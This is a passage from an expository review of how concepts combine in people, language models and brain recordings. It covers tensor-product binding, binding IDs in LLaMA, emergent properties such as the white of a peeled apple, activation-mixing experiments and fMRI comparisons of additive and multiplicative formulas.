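If we ignore the rescaling between layers, this is CAOSS with H as the identity matrix and M = aW. The number a depends on how well the two words match, so several attention heads together could give "plastic" different effects on "clock" and "texture", which CAOSS can't do. To test this, researchers could record what attention adds at "clock" in "plastic clock" and insert it at "dye" in "plastic dye". If the inserted vector carries the relation, the model should describe a dye made of plastic instead of a dye for plastic.

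### The systematicity challenge

GPT-3's reversed compounds illustrate an older objection to neural networks. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if thoughts consist of symbols in different roles, because the same symbols and rules produce both thoughts. But a network that only associates patterns could learn one thought without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn added that a network with symbols and roles would only implement the symbolic theory in neurons.

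To meet the challenge with vectors, a network has to record which word fills which role, which is known as the binding problem. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed giving each role a vector too, and multiplying every entry of the word's vector by every entry of the role's. The result is a matrix called a tensor product, written f ⊗ r, where f is the vector for the filler (the word) and r is the vector for the role.

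Let the modifier role be (0.6, 0.8) and the head role (0.8, −0.6). Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. With the earlier vectors for dog and house, the matrices are:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| dog ⊗ modifier | 2.4, 3.2 | 0, 0 |
| house ⊗ head | 0, 0 | 3.2, −2.4 |
| "dog house" (the sum of the two above) | 2.4, 3.2 | 3.2, −2.4 |
| "house dog" | 3.2, −2.4 | 2.4, 3.2 |

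To find the head of "dog house", we take the dot product of each row with the head role. The first row gives 2.4 × 0.8 − 3.2 × 0.6 = 0, and the second gives 3.2 × 0.8 + 2.4 × 0.6 = 4, so the result is (0, 4), the vector for house. Doing the same with the modifier role gives (4, 0), the vector for dog. Unbinding is exact here because the roles are at right angles. Any word can go into either role, so a system that can represent "dog house" can also represent "house dog".

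The matrices get large quickly. A word and a role with 1,000 entries each produce a million numbers, and using the result as part of a longer phrase multiplies the size again. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Tony Plate reduced the cost with circular convolution, which adds up groups of entries in the matrix so that the result is no longer than the original vectors. For vectors with two entries, it is

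(f₁r₁ + f₂r₂, f₁r₂ + f₂r₁).

In the example, "dog house" becomes (0, 6.4) and "house dog" becomes (6.4, 0). Convolving dog directly with house wouldn't distinguish the two phrases, because the result would be the same in either order. Because of compression, unbinding generally gives only a noisy version of the word, which the system has to match against a list of known words.

Piantadosi and colleagues cite systems of this kind, which can encode trees, graphs and programming languages, as evidence that vectors can represent structured thought. *Multiplicative processing in the modeling of cognitive activities in large neural networks* describes similar work on grammar. These systems show that vectors can support systematic thought, but not that brains or language models use such systems. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still call the systems implementations of symbols.

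### Binding by multiplying or by adding

In 2020, the cognitive scientists Andrea Martin and Leonidas Doumas argued that people don't bind by multiplying. Cacti and penguins have little in common, but people judge a fuzzy cactus and a fuzzy penguin to be more alike, because both are fuzzy. Tensor products can't reproduce this, since

(f₁ ⊗ r)·(f₂ ⊗ r) = (f₁·f₂)(r·r).

If cactus and penguin are at right angles, f₁·f₂ is zero, and so is the similarity of the two products. Sharing a role makes no difference. With addition, the similarity is

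(f₁ + r)·(f₂ + r) = f₁·f₂ + f₁·r + f₂·r + r·r.

If all the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, this is 1, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.5. Addition also keeps the meaning of a word independent of its role. *A mechanism for the cortical computation of hierarchical linguistic structure* explains that this matters because someone who understands "Fun games waste time" knows that other things can waste time, or waste something else, without any change in what "waste" means.

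The experiments count against the simplest use of tensor products, but not against every theory that includes multiplication. People might judge similarity by first unbinding the properties of each thing and noticing that both are fuzzy, rather than by comparing whole representations. A system could also store the role and the word alongside their product, which would make the representations of the fuzzy cactus and the fuzzy penguin similar again.

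A worse problem, specific to addition, is that a sum doesn't preserve which items were paired. A fuzzy cactus and a smooth penguin have the same sum as a smooth cactus and a fuzzy penguin. Theories that bind by adding therefore need another way to keep the pairs apart. Martin and Doumas use timing, with the units for each pair active at a different moment. The LISA model, as *Neural dynamic foundations of a theory of higher cognition* describes it, represents "Bill loves Mary" with one group of neurons linking Bill to the role of lover and another linking Mary to the role of beloved.

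### Binding IDs in language models

Language models seem to bind by adding too, but what they add also marks which pair each word belongs to. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short passages that put Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, then asked for Bob's city. They proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract label, which they call a binding ID, and adds a vector for it to both members:

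activation at "France" = France + b₀
activation at "Thailand" = Thailand + b₁.

The activations at "Alice" and "Bob" contain matching vectors for the same two IDs. To answer the question, the model finds the country whose ID matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. First, they replaced the activation at one country's name with the activation at the country name in the same position in another passage. The model then assigned the new country to the same person, and its answer about the other person didn't change. Next, they altered the activations' position information so that the two people or the two countries swapped positions. This had almost no effect, so the IDs can't simply be positions.

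The most direct test changed only the IDs. The researchers estimated b₁ − b₀ by averaging the difference between the activations at the second and first countries over 500 samples. They added this estimate to the activation at "France" and subtracted it from the activation at "Thailand". If the IDs are vectors, France should now belong to Bob and Thailand to Alice. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that was correct in the original passage.

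| Intervention | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

Swapping both restores the original answers because each person's ID again matches the right country's. This rules out the possibility that the intervention just disrupts the model. So does the finding that random vectors have no effect.

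The success of a single difference vector is also evidence against tensor products. If the model multiplied each country by an ID, changing the ID would require adding

France ⊗ (b₁ − b₀),

which is different for every country. An average over countries could still work to some extent if their vectors had a lot in common. But the vectors also worked across tasks. With three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, IDs from the same task gave 88% accuracy, IDs from a task about fruits gave 80%, and IDs from one about coloured shapes gave 71%. Those from a task with longer answers, taken from short biographies, did worse at 47%.

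IDs also form a continuous space. Many weighted sums of ID vectors worked as new IDs, but when two IDs were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, as if the model couldn't distinguish them. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that some attention heads compare the IDs. Attention scores depend on products of two activations, so a model could bind by adding vectors and then use multiplication to look up the answer.

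Binding IDs aren't the only mechanism. Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model attached the attribute directly to the entity. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) goes further. It covers nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and ten tasks, and distinguishes three ways of finding the answer to a question such as "Who loves pie?":

- A positional mechanism uses the pair's place in the list, such as third.
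- A lexical mechanism uses the other member of the pair, in this case "pie".
- A reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer itself.

The positional mechanism works well for pairs near the beginning or end of the text but becomes unreliable in the middle, where the other two mechanisms provide a sharper signal. "Positional" here refers to order in the list, so this doesn't conflict with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving the activations made little difference. However, their account is based on lists of two or three pairs and is incomplete for longer ones.

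### What the binding experiments match

Binding IDs use the same formula as steering, an activation plus a vector, which is consistent with Martin and Doumas's view that binding is additive. The IDs record that Alice and France belong together, but not that Alice is the resident and France the place, so they aren't roles. They are closer to what psychologists call object files, the temporary records people are thought to keep of the colour, shape and other properties of each object they see. For "dog house", a model would also need to mark which word is the head, and none of these experiments tested compounds.

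The mechanistic evidence is much stronger for binding than for relations, because the model adds the binding IDs itself and the swaps change its answers in the predicted way. This evidence also bears on the systematicity challenge, since a model that can attach any country to any person has much of the flexibility that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. The model acquired this flexibility through training, without anyone building in symbols, though Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that it has learned to implement them. Only the larger models in Feng and Steinhardt's tests had clear binding IDs, so a network's design doesn't guarantee this flexibility even though training can produce it.

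None of these experiments compared models with people, so there is no comparable evidence that their behaviour matches. A good test would be to give both the same long lists of coloured shapes and compare which colours they attach to the wrong shape. After a brief glimpse of a green square and a blue circle, people sometimes report a green circle, and when they recall a list, they tend to remember the middle worst. If a model relies on order in the list, its mistakes should mostly involve neighbouring pairs from the middle, and moving two binding IDs closer together should produce more of these mistakes.

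## Peeled apple: properties that neither part has

Binding keeps track of which properties belong to which thing, but some combinations have properties that neither part had. Apples are typically red and peeled things have no particular colour, yet a peeled apple is white. White is an emergent property of the combination. Red is a cancelled property, because apples often have it and peeled apples don't. Most of the operations described so far strengthen, weaken, remove or pair up properties that the parts already have, so they can explain how the red disappears but not where the white comes from.

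In *Feature Availability in Conceptual Combination* (1992), the psychologists Ken Springer and Gregory Murphy asked people whether statements such as "peeled apples are white" and "peeled apples are round" were true. In the paper's three experiments, people confirmed emergent properties, such as "white", more easily than inherited ones, such as "round", even when the words appeared extremely fast. If people first retrieved what they know about apples and only then worked out what peeling changes, "round" should have been easier.

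### What a conjunction inherits

In 1987, Hampton studied how properties change when two categories, such as pets and birds, are combined. For each pair, separate groups of people listed properties of the first category, of the second, and of the conjunction in both orders. New groups then rated how important each property was for each category, on a scale from necessary to impossible. Hampton later wrote that a property's importance for the two parts predicted its importance for the conjunction with a multiple correlation of about 0.8. The ratings had a reliability of 0.85, which left little more to predict.

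The exceptions included both lost and gained properties. Pet birds lose the cuddliness of pets and the winter migration of birds, and they gain living in cages. Neither change is illogical. If all fish have gills, all pet fish must too, but a property that is only usual for birds can be rare among pet birds, and one that is rare for birds can be usual among them. Overextension, however, does break a rule of logic.

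Emergent properties were rare in *Emergent Attributes in Combined Concepts* (Hampton, 1996). People considered 37 of the 174 properties unimportant for both parts, and only three of those were important for the conjunction in both orders: pet birds are small and live in cages, and sports which are games have spectators. Another eight emerged in only one order. "Small" is doubtful, because people may have compared pet birds with different things when they rated pets and birds.

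New properties are much more common when the parts clash. In a later study, people judged combinations of social stereotypes, such as an Oxford graduate who works in a factory. Of 63 properties that they considered false of both groups, they accepted 22 (35%) for the combination, including "lazy" and "disaffected". Hampton also asked people to imagine objects that don't exist, such as a piece of furniture that is also a fruit. By his rough count, 19 people came up with about 170 new properties, compared with 220 that came mainly from one part. Fruit rots and furniture is supposed to last, so some people imagined a fruit that decays very slowly, and others imagined furniture that needs regular replacement.

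### Background knowledge and blending

Hampton distinguishes two sources of emergent properties. The first is knowledge of actual examples. People know that pet birds live in cages because they have seen parrots and budgies, and most of the emergent properties in the 1987 study seem to come from this source. The second is reasoning about a situation. Someone who has never heard of a pet skunk can imagine one in the living room, realize that it might spray, and conclude that its owner must have had its scent glands removed.

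Murphy's own theory, the concept specialisation model, gives background knowledge a larger role. Like the selective modification model, it fills slots, but it adds a process called elaboration (Wisniewski and Gentner, 1991). For a peeled apple, "peeled" might fill a slot for the state of the surface. Elaboration would then use the knowledge that an apple's colour is in its skin and that its flesh is white. This account is plausible, but it doesn't tell us which of the many things people know about apples they will use. Hampton similarly objects that replacing prototypes with small theories doesn't make combination any easier to explain.

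Conceptual blending, a theory by the linguist Gilles Fauconnier and the cognitive scientist Mark Turner, covers the same ground more broadly. People match up elements of two concepts, carry some of them over into a new concept (the blend), and fill it out with what they know. Part of this can be written as a formula. Let I₁ and I₂ be sets of statements about the two concepts, S₁ and S₂ the statements people select from each, and K their background knowledge. The blend is then

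B = everything that follows from S₁, S₂ and K together.

A property is emergent if it is in B but follows neither from I₁ and K alone nor from I₂ and K alone. It is cancelled if it is in I₁ or I₂ but not in B. For the peeled apple, people leave "has a red skin" out of S₁, take "has no skin" from the other concept, and use K to conclude that the outside is white.

The formula doesn't specify how people choose S₁ and S₂, which is the hard part. Lynn (2026), in *Conceptual blending in humans and language models*, points out that a houseboat and a boathouse combine the same two concepts but take different things from each. If theorists can choose S₁ and S₂ after seeing the result, the theory can describe almost any combination, just as an adjustable interference term can describe almost any rating. Blending is easier to make precise in mathematics, where concepts have explicit definitions. *Formal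 Conceptual Blending as a Fundamental Tool for Artificial Mathematical Intelligence* (Gómez-Ramírez and Turner, 2026) surveys formal models for doing so.

### A benchmark for language models

In *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can handle such properties. They started from comparisons in books, news and other text, such as an economy "as unstable as an apple on a toothpick", and excluded phrases that appear in a large database of common concepts. They then used GPT-4o mini and human raters to build a dataset of 12,315 phrase–property pairs. The property is emergent in 2,501 pairs, cancelled in 1,613 and inherited from a part in 8,201.

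In one task, a model sees a phrase and has to name an emergent or a cancelled property. In another, it sees a noun and a property, and has to add a modifier so that the property emerges. For "apple" and "rare", "blue apple" is a good answer because neither apples nor blue things are rare. GPT-4o scored the answers by rating, from 0 to 1, how strongly the phrase and each of its parts have the property. The emergence score is

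phrase − (the higher of the two parts),

or zero if that is negative. If "white" gets 0.9 for peeled apples, 0.2 for apples and 0.1 for peeled things, it scores 0.7. The cancellation score subtracts the other way round. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with those of people.

The researchers tested six models. The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100, for two of them and for a group of students.

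| Task | Students | o1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with added method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an emergent property | 49.2 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Name a cancelled property | 58.6 | 68.4 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Add a modifier to create a property | 38.0 | 32.6 | 20.4 | 26.9 |

The students did better than the models at producing emergent properties, while o1 did better than the students at naming cancelled ones. The models' suggestions usually fitted the phrase, but often fitted one of its parts nearly as well. For example, "delicious" is true of an apple on a toothpick, but also of any other apple.

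However, the comparison favours the students. There were only five of them, but up to three answered each question and the researchers counted the best answer, whereas the models' scores are averages over separate attempts. When the researchers took the best of five attempts by o1, its scores rose to 60.9, 78.9 and 49.7, all higher than the students'. This gave o1 an advantage because it had more attempts, but the human lead on emergent properties is still uncertain. All six models also date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

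In a third task, GPT-4o classified properties as emergent, inherited, cancelled or unrelated. It got 56% right, compared with 81% for people on the first three types. Its main error was to call inherited properties emergent, which it did 60% of the time. The distinction isn't always clear to people either, since the raters who labelled the emergent properties agreed only modestly with each other.

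The added method in the last column is based on spreading activation, a psychological theory that thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier to retrieve. ("Activation" here means availability in memory, not a vector.) The method collects concepts related to each word in the phrase, has GPT-4o discard the irrelevant ones, and repeats this up to five times before GPT-4o answers. Without the discarding step, the score for cancelled properties fell to 55.6, almost the same as GPT-4o's score with no added method. This fits the idea that the hard part of combining concepts is selecting the relevant knowledge. But the method works through prompts, so its success doesn't show that activation spreads this way inside the network.

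### Mixing a poetry prize with a broken leg

In 2023, a researcher tried to combine concepts by adding activations in FLAN-T5, a Google model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. After further training on descriptions of feelings, the model predicted that someone who wins a poetry competition would feel elated and proud, and that someone who breaks a leg would feel pain, shock and a sense of loss. The researcher added the activations for the broken leg to those for the competition after the ninth of the encoder's 12 blocks. The output described pain, surprise and "a sense of triumph" at overcoming a physical and mental challenge.

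Neither original answer mentioned overcoming anything, so this looks like an emergent property. But it depended on the strength. At a tenth of the strength, the answer was the same as for the competition alone. At one and a half times the strength, the answer no longer mentioned triumph and described the person as devastated and a bit scared.

Other mixtures gave less impressive results. Adding chicken pie to tacos mostly produced a list of ingredients from both, though one version included cumin, which was in neither original recipe. Adding a cheese sandwich to a ham sandwich produced a sandwich with neither ham nor cheese. Information from "people who win the lottery" led LLaMA-7B to write that people who break their legs generally feel "better after a few days". That might be a blend, but it is also true of people who have only broken their legs.

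The researcher judged these results by eye and had no measure of how well the concepts had merged. In a stricter test, people would list the properties of each mixture and its parts without knowing which was which. The test would also compare the mixtures with the model's answers to an ordinary question about someone who wins a poetry competition and breaks a leg.

### How a sum can produce a new property

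The addition itself can't be what creates the triumph or the white. Suppose a layer is linear, meaning that it does nothing but multiply its input by a matrix M. Then

M(a + b) = Ma + Mb.

If neither Ma nor Mb has a component in the direction for white, their sum has none either. Adding more linear layers wouldn't help, because applying several matrices in a row is equivalent to applying a single one.

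One threshold unit is enough to change this. Suppose a unit receives 1 from "apple" and 1 from "peeled", and responds only if the total is at least 1.5:

f(z) = 1 if z ≥ 1.5, and 0 otherwise.

When the unit responds, it adds 1 to white and subtracts 1 from red.

| Input | Total | Unit's response | White afterwards | Red afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Peeled | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
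| Apple + peeled | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

So f(a) and f(b) are both zero, but f(a + b) isn't. A single unit has produced an emergent property and cancelled an old one. For a peeled orange, "orange" adds nothing to the unit's input, so the total is only 1 and white doesn't appear.

The addition is therefore only the first step of the combination. It puts "apple" and "peeled" in one vector, where a later unit can respond to the pair. The unit's weights, learned in training, store the knowledge that peeled apples are white. This resembles Hampton's first source of emergent properties, knowledge of actual examples. A language model has far more neurons, and they respond more gradually than this unit, but the principle is the same. GPT2-Medium seems to do something similar when a feed-forward update turns "Poland" into "Warsaw".

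The unit's response also depends on the operation and its strength. Averaging the two vectors instead of adding them gives a total of 1, so the white never appears, even though the average points in the same direction as the sum. Doubling the vector for "peeled" makes the unit respond even without an apple, so a peeled orange also comes out white. A surprising output from a steered model could likewise be an error caused by too strong a vector rather than a genuine combination.

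The layer where the researcher adds the vectors should also matter. The model can combine two meanings only if earlier layers have already worked them out from the words and enough processing remains after the addition. In FLAN-T5, mixing vectors in early blocks tended to put unrelated ideas side by side, while mixing them in later blocks gave better blends. But the whole decoder comes after the encoder's last block, so this result doesn't show that the model needs little processing after the addition.

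### Whether blending needs a body

A language model's information about apples comes mostly from text, whereas people have peeled them. Lynn argues that this difference affects how each blends concepts. A blend requires selecting some properties over others, and people select them according to a goal. Someone who needs to change a light bulb can see a chair as a step, because the goal makes height and support relevant and upholstery irrelevant. On this view, human goals ultimately come from the body's needs, and what a chair is good for also depends on the body. People also act on their blends, notice when one fails, and revise it.

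A language model, by contrast, gets its goals from training and from the prompt. It can recommend standing on a chair, but nothing happens to it if the chair breaks. Lynn concludes that models will blend concepts well when the prompt and training data guide them, and badly in unfamiliar situations that call for long-term goals or an understanding of cause and effect.

The gap in blending theory is real, and goals are a sensible way to fill it. But a goal can guide selection wherever it comes from. If someone asks a model how to reach a light bulb, height and support are relevant for the model too. Lynn illustrates the theory with a small program that works out how an unfamiliar aircraft flies by combining features of a helicopter and an aeroplane. The program has no body either, so it supports the claim about goals better than the claim about embodiment. Lynn doesn't report an experiment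 comparing people with models.

*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan et al., 2026) argues that language contains much of what people have learned about the world, and that a powerful enough learner can recover many of the concepts and causal relations behind human thought from text alone. For example, a model can read that peeled apples are white without ever seeing one.

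The evidence so far partly supports both sides. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on about 4,400 words. Models without sensory training recovered the features of human concepts that don't involve the senses or movement, but not those that do. This suggests that a text-only model would have the most trouble with blends that depend on how things feel or move. Lynn largely accepts this, and also accepts that models with cameras, tools or robot bodies can acquire some grounding. The remaining claim covers only blends that have to guide action, and it is more believable than the claim that blending in general needs a body.

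### From pooled properties to new ones

Adding activations resembles the pooling step of Hampton's composite prototype model, and the later layers would then perform its other steps. The comparison with the later layers isn't a useful formal match, because a network with enough nonlinear units can approximate almost any rule.

People do sometimes seem to work in this order. In a study of hybrid products that Hampton describes, people's first ideas for a pillow that is also a telephone just combined the features of both. Second attempts at combining dissimilar products were more integrated, such as a pillow that moves gently when someone calls. But inventing something over several attempts is very different from understanding "peeled apple" in a fraction of a second.

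No study has yet shown that mixed activations match people's behaviour. The 2023 experiments didn't compare the mixtures with people's descriptions, and Song and colleagues gave their models prompts without changing any activations. A researcher could use Hampton's method to test for a match by adding the activations for "pet" and "bird", asking the model to rate the same properties for each part and for the mixture, and checking whether the mixture loses cuddliness and gains an association with cages. To match people, mixtures of things that rarely go together, such as fruit and furniture, should also produce many more new properties than mixtures of sports and games, rather than a similar number for every pair.

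The threshold unit makes a mechanistic match possible, but doesn't show that language models process "peeled apple" this way. Researchers could test this by examining the updates at "apple" when a model processes the phrase normally. If models do work this way, attention should first bring in "peeled", and neurons in later layers should then add white and subtract red. With those neurons switched off, the model should still represent the apple as round and skinless, but get its colour wrong.

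The order of these steps may also reveal a difference from people. At the word "apple", a model can represent "round" before it has any information about "peeled", but it can represent "white" only after it has that information. Springer and Murphy found that people confirm "white" more easily than "round". Layers aren't units of time, so the two results don't directly conflict, but researchers could compare how strongly the model represents each property at the last layer. If "round" is still stronger there for most phrases of this kind, the model probably combines the concepts differently from people.

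## Young man: sums and products tested on brain recordings

Brain scans can also produce vectors. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons. It gives a number for each voxel, a block of the brain about 3 millimetres across. The numbers for one region while someone thinks of a young man form a vector, so researchers can check whether that vector is some combination of the vectors for "young" and "man".

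### Young, man and young man

Most of this work compares adding the brain's responses to two words with multiplying them. Suppose a region has three voxels, which respond (2, 1, 0) to "young" and (1, 3, 2) to "man". The sum is (3, 4, 2), and the voxel-by-voxel product is (2, 3, 0). A voxel that responds to only one of the words is zero in the product but not in the sum. Researchers therefore tend to read a sum as two concepts that are active together but haven't yet combined, and a product as the features the concepts share.

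In *An early stage of conceptual combination*, Baron, Thompson-Schill and colleagues (2010) recorded patterns of brain activity while people categorised faces, both for complex concepts such as "young man" and for their parts. In one region towards the front of the left temporal lobe, the sum of the patterns for "young" and "man" reliably predicted the pattern for "young man".

A follow-up study, *Evidence for conceptual combination in the left anterior temporal lobe* (Baron and Osherson, 2011), used faces that differed in sex and age. It treated "woman" as a combination of "female" and "adult", and "boy" as a combination of "male" and "child". According to *Compositionality in the semantic network*, products predicted the patterns for the combined concepts in only two regions, the left anterior temporal lobe and the posterior cingulate cortex. Sums worked in many regions, including the left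 anterior temporal lobe, so the region from the first study fitted both formulas. "Boy" is a weaker test than "young man", because people may remember what boys are like instead of combining "male" with "child".

### Comparing distances instead of patterns

Many fMRI studies of phrases have no recordings for the separate words. Researchers can use word vectors from text instead, but the 400 entries of a word vector don't correspond to the voxels in a brain region. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing distances:

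1. Compute a vector for each phrase from the formula, and measure how far apart every two phrases are.
2. Measure how far apart the recorded patterns for the same phrases are.
3. Check whether the two lists of distances put the pairs in a similar order, using a rank correlation.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Pair of phrases | Distance from the formula | Distance in the brain region |
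|---|---|---|
| ski jacket, rain coat | 0.2 | 3 |
| rain coat, apple tree | 0.8 | 5 |
| ski jacket, apple tree | 0.9 | 7 |

The order is the same in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1, although the units differ.

Representational similarity analysis can't detect some differences between formulas. For example, it can't distinguish adding from averaging if the researcher measures distance with cosine similarity, because the sum and the average of two word vectors point in the same direction. In the threshold-unit example, that difference determined whether the peeled apple turned white.

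### A re-analysis of four studies

*Compositionality in the semantic network* applied this method to four earlier fMRI experiments with 85 participants in total. The participants all read two-word English phrases, but their tasks differed. One group only checked whether either word had appeared in the same position in the previous phrase. The other groups judged whether a phrase made sense, whether its words were related, or whether it was familiar.

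The researchers combined word2vec vectors by adding them, by multiplying them entry by entry, and by using CAOSS, which multiplies each vector by a matrix for its role before adding. They compared the results with recordings from four brain regions, controlling for spelling, word frequency, concreteness and the part of the scanning session.

They expected the product to fit the left anterior temporal lobe best, because earlier studies had linked that region to phrases in which both words describe the same thing, such as "red boat". They expected CAOSS to fit the angular gyri, towards the back of the brain on each side, because those regions seemed to handle relations, as in "crayon box", where word order matters.

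They didn't predict which formula would fit the left inferior frontal gyrus, which includes part of Broca's area. Some researchers think it is involved only because unusual phrases take more effort to interpret. A match with the product or CAOSS would suggest that the region also represents the combined meaning.

The table gives a Z score for each formula, which is higher when participants' correlations were more consistently above zero. A score had to be at least about 2.24 to count as significant.

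| Region | Predicted formula | Sum | Product | CAOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left anterior temporal lobe | Product | 1.39 | 2.09 | 0.21 |
| Left angular gyrus | CAOSS | 3.56 (significant) | 1.32 | 0.50 |
| Right angular gyrus | CAOSS | 1.32 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Left inferior frontal gyrus | Product or CAOSS | 2.00 | 2.30 (significant) | 0.02 |

CAOSS failed in every region. The product narrowly missed significance in the left anterior temporal lobe, where fMRI signals are often weak. The left angular gyrus matched the sum, but at least partly because it also matched the second word on its own, with a score of 2.89.

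In the left inferior frontal gyrus, the product also fitted the recordings of the 23 people who only had to compare words with the previous phrase (Z = 2.21). The researchers conclude that this region combines meanings automatically, even when the task doesn't require it. A wider search through regions involved in meaning found two clusters that matched the product, one in the same gyrus and one in the left superior temporal sulcus. No other formula produced a cluster.

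These effects are fairly small. A rough effect size, the Z score divided by the square root of the number of participants, is 0.25 for the product in the left inferior frontal gyrus and 0.39 for the sum in the left angular gyrus. It measures how consistent the match was across people, not how much of the brain's activity the formula explains. Oddly, the effect size for the product was larger, at 0.46, among the 23 people who didn't need to think about meaning, though an estimate from so few people is imprecise.

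The evidence that the product beats the sum is even weaker. In the left inferior frontal gyrus, the product scored 2.30 and the sum 2.00, but the tests compared each formula with zero, not with the other. The significance threshold corrected for testing four regions but not for testing several formulas in each. With a correction for all 12 combinations in the table, the sum in the left angular gyrus would remain significant, but the product in the frontal gyrus would not. The wider search corrected for the number of places it examined, so it gives the product some further support, but it used the same recordings.

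The product also ignores word order. In two of the four experiments, half of the phrases were meaningless reversals such as "jacket ski", which has the same product as "ski jacket". A region whose activity matches the product may therefore represent which two words appeared and how their meanings overlap, but not what the phrase means.

The researchers also tested 45 familiar phrases that had their own word vectors, to see whether the brain retrieves a phrase's stored meaning, combines the meanings of its parts, or does both. Neither the phrases' own vectors nor the vectors combined from their parts significantly matched the brain recordings. With few phrases and only 45 participants, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

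### Hug mother and fold napkin

A more direct test combines brain patterns recorded from the same people, without using word vectors. In *From words to phrases*, Yang and Bi (2022) had 27 people silently read Chinese verbs and nouns, then phrases made from them. Five phrases described social actions, such as "hug mother", and five described handling an object, such as "fold napkin". Another ten were mismatched, such as "hug cube". Participants saw every word and phrase at least eight times, whereas those in the four re-analysed experiments saw each phrase only once.

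For each phrase, the researchers added or multiplied the patterns for its two words and correlated the result with the pattern for the phrase. In a visual region on the right side of the brain, next to an area that responds to faces, both formulas predicted social phrases better than object phrases. The product also predicted social phrases better than mismatched ones (p = 0.038), while the same comparison for the sum fell just short of significance (p = 0.076). Neither formula showed these differences in the anterior temporal lobes or the angular gyri, and neither worked for object phrases in any region.

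The anterior temporal lobes responded to social phrases in similar ways, even though the patterns for the separate words didn't predict these responses. Yang and Bi suggest that these regions may represent the completed meaning of a social phrase rather than the process of combining its words.

Sums and products can be hard to tell apart for a mathematical reason. Suppose a voxel's response to any word is an average level m plus a deviation, which is a for "hug" and b for "mother". The product is then

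(m + a)(m + b) = m² + m(a + b) + ab.

If the deviations are small compared with m, the last term hardly matters, and the product rises and falls with the sum. For example, if three voxels respond (11, 9, 10) to "hug" and (12, 10, 12) to "mother", the sums are 23, 19 and 22, and the products are 132, 90 and 120. Both formulas put the voxels in the same order, so a rank correlation, which Yang and Bi used, would give both formulas the same score.

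The formulas differ more when responses lie on both sides of zero, but then the product is harder to interpret. Since −2 × −3 = 6, the product predicts that a voxel that becomes less active for each word will become more active for the phrase, which makes little sense as a shared feature.

### What a sum or a product would mean

Brain recordings can show a sum even if no neurons compute one. A voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. If some respond to "young" and others to "man", the voxel's signal is roughly their total, even if no neuron receives information about both words. The fMRI signal also takes several seconds to rise and fall, so the signal for one word can overlap with the signal for the next.

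Two concepts can also be active together without forming a phrase. "France cheese" and "French cheese" bring nearly the same ideas to mind, but only the second is a normal English phrase. Li and Pylkkänen (2021), in *Disentangling Semantic Composition and Semantic Association in the Left Temporal Lobe*, compared such pairs using magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond. Among 42 English speakers, the left anterior temporal lobe was most sensitive to phrases whose words were closely associated, such as "French cheese", while a region further back responded more to phrases such as "Korean cheese". Studies of sums need controls like these because the vectors for "France" and "cheese" can be added even though the words don't form a normal phrase.

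The brain may also do more than add concepts together. Law, Lambon Ralph and Hauk (2026), in *A common framework for semantic memory and semantic composition*, recorded magnetic and electrical signals while 36 people read nouns and phrases such as "bad lettuce" and "fake lettuce". They used signals from the anterior temporal lobes to train classifiers, on nouns alone, to distinguish concrete nouns, such as "lettuce", from abstract ones, such as "reason". The classifiers worked better on phrases with adjectives like "bad" than on phrases with adjectives like "fake".

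A plain sum doesn't readily explain that difference, because adding the same "fake" vector to every noun would leave concrete and abstract nouns as far apart as before. The addition could still move some nouns past the classifier's cut-off, so the result is evidence against a plain sum but doesn't rule it out. The result also fits the earlier point that "fake" has to change different properties of different nouns.

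Interpreting the product as the features two words share assumes that each entry stands for one feature. Entries in word2vec vectors have no such meaning, and rotating the axes would change the products while leaving every distance between words the same. Individual neurons may not stand for single features either. Yan and Hayden (2026) report that neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, respond to many unrelated words. A neuron could therefore respond to "young" and "man" for different reasons, and the product would wrongly count this as a shared feature.

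Shared features would also be an odd basis for understanding phrases. Skis and jackets have little in common, but people know what a ski jacket is. Conceptor AND has the same problem. Yang and Bi offer a more promising interpretation, in which each word adjusts how much the other one's features count. The product can be written as

young ⊙ man = D × man,

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication and D is a matrix with the entries of "young" on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This has the same form as the attention weights that people use to compare objects by size or kind, except that the modifier sets the weights. Many current language models also multiply vectors entry by entry inside their feed-forward networks, so the operation is available to them too.

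### Recordings from single neurons

Electrodes in patients who need brain surgery can record individual neurons, which avoids the problem of mixing many neurons in one voxel. Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus*, found that responses to a word reflect the words before it. An earlier version of the study, *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, describes the pattern as a weighted sum, based on recordings from people listening to podcasts. For "young man", this would be roughly

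response to "man" = man + a × young,

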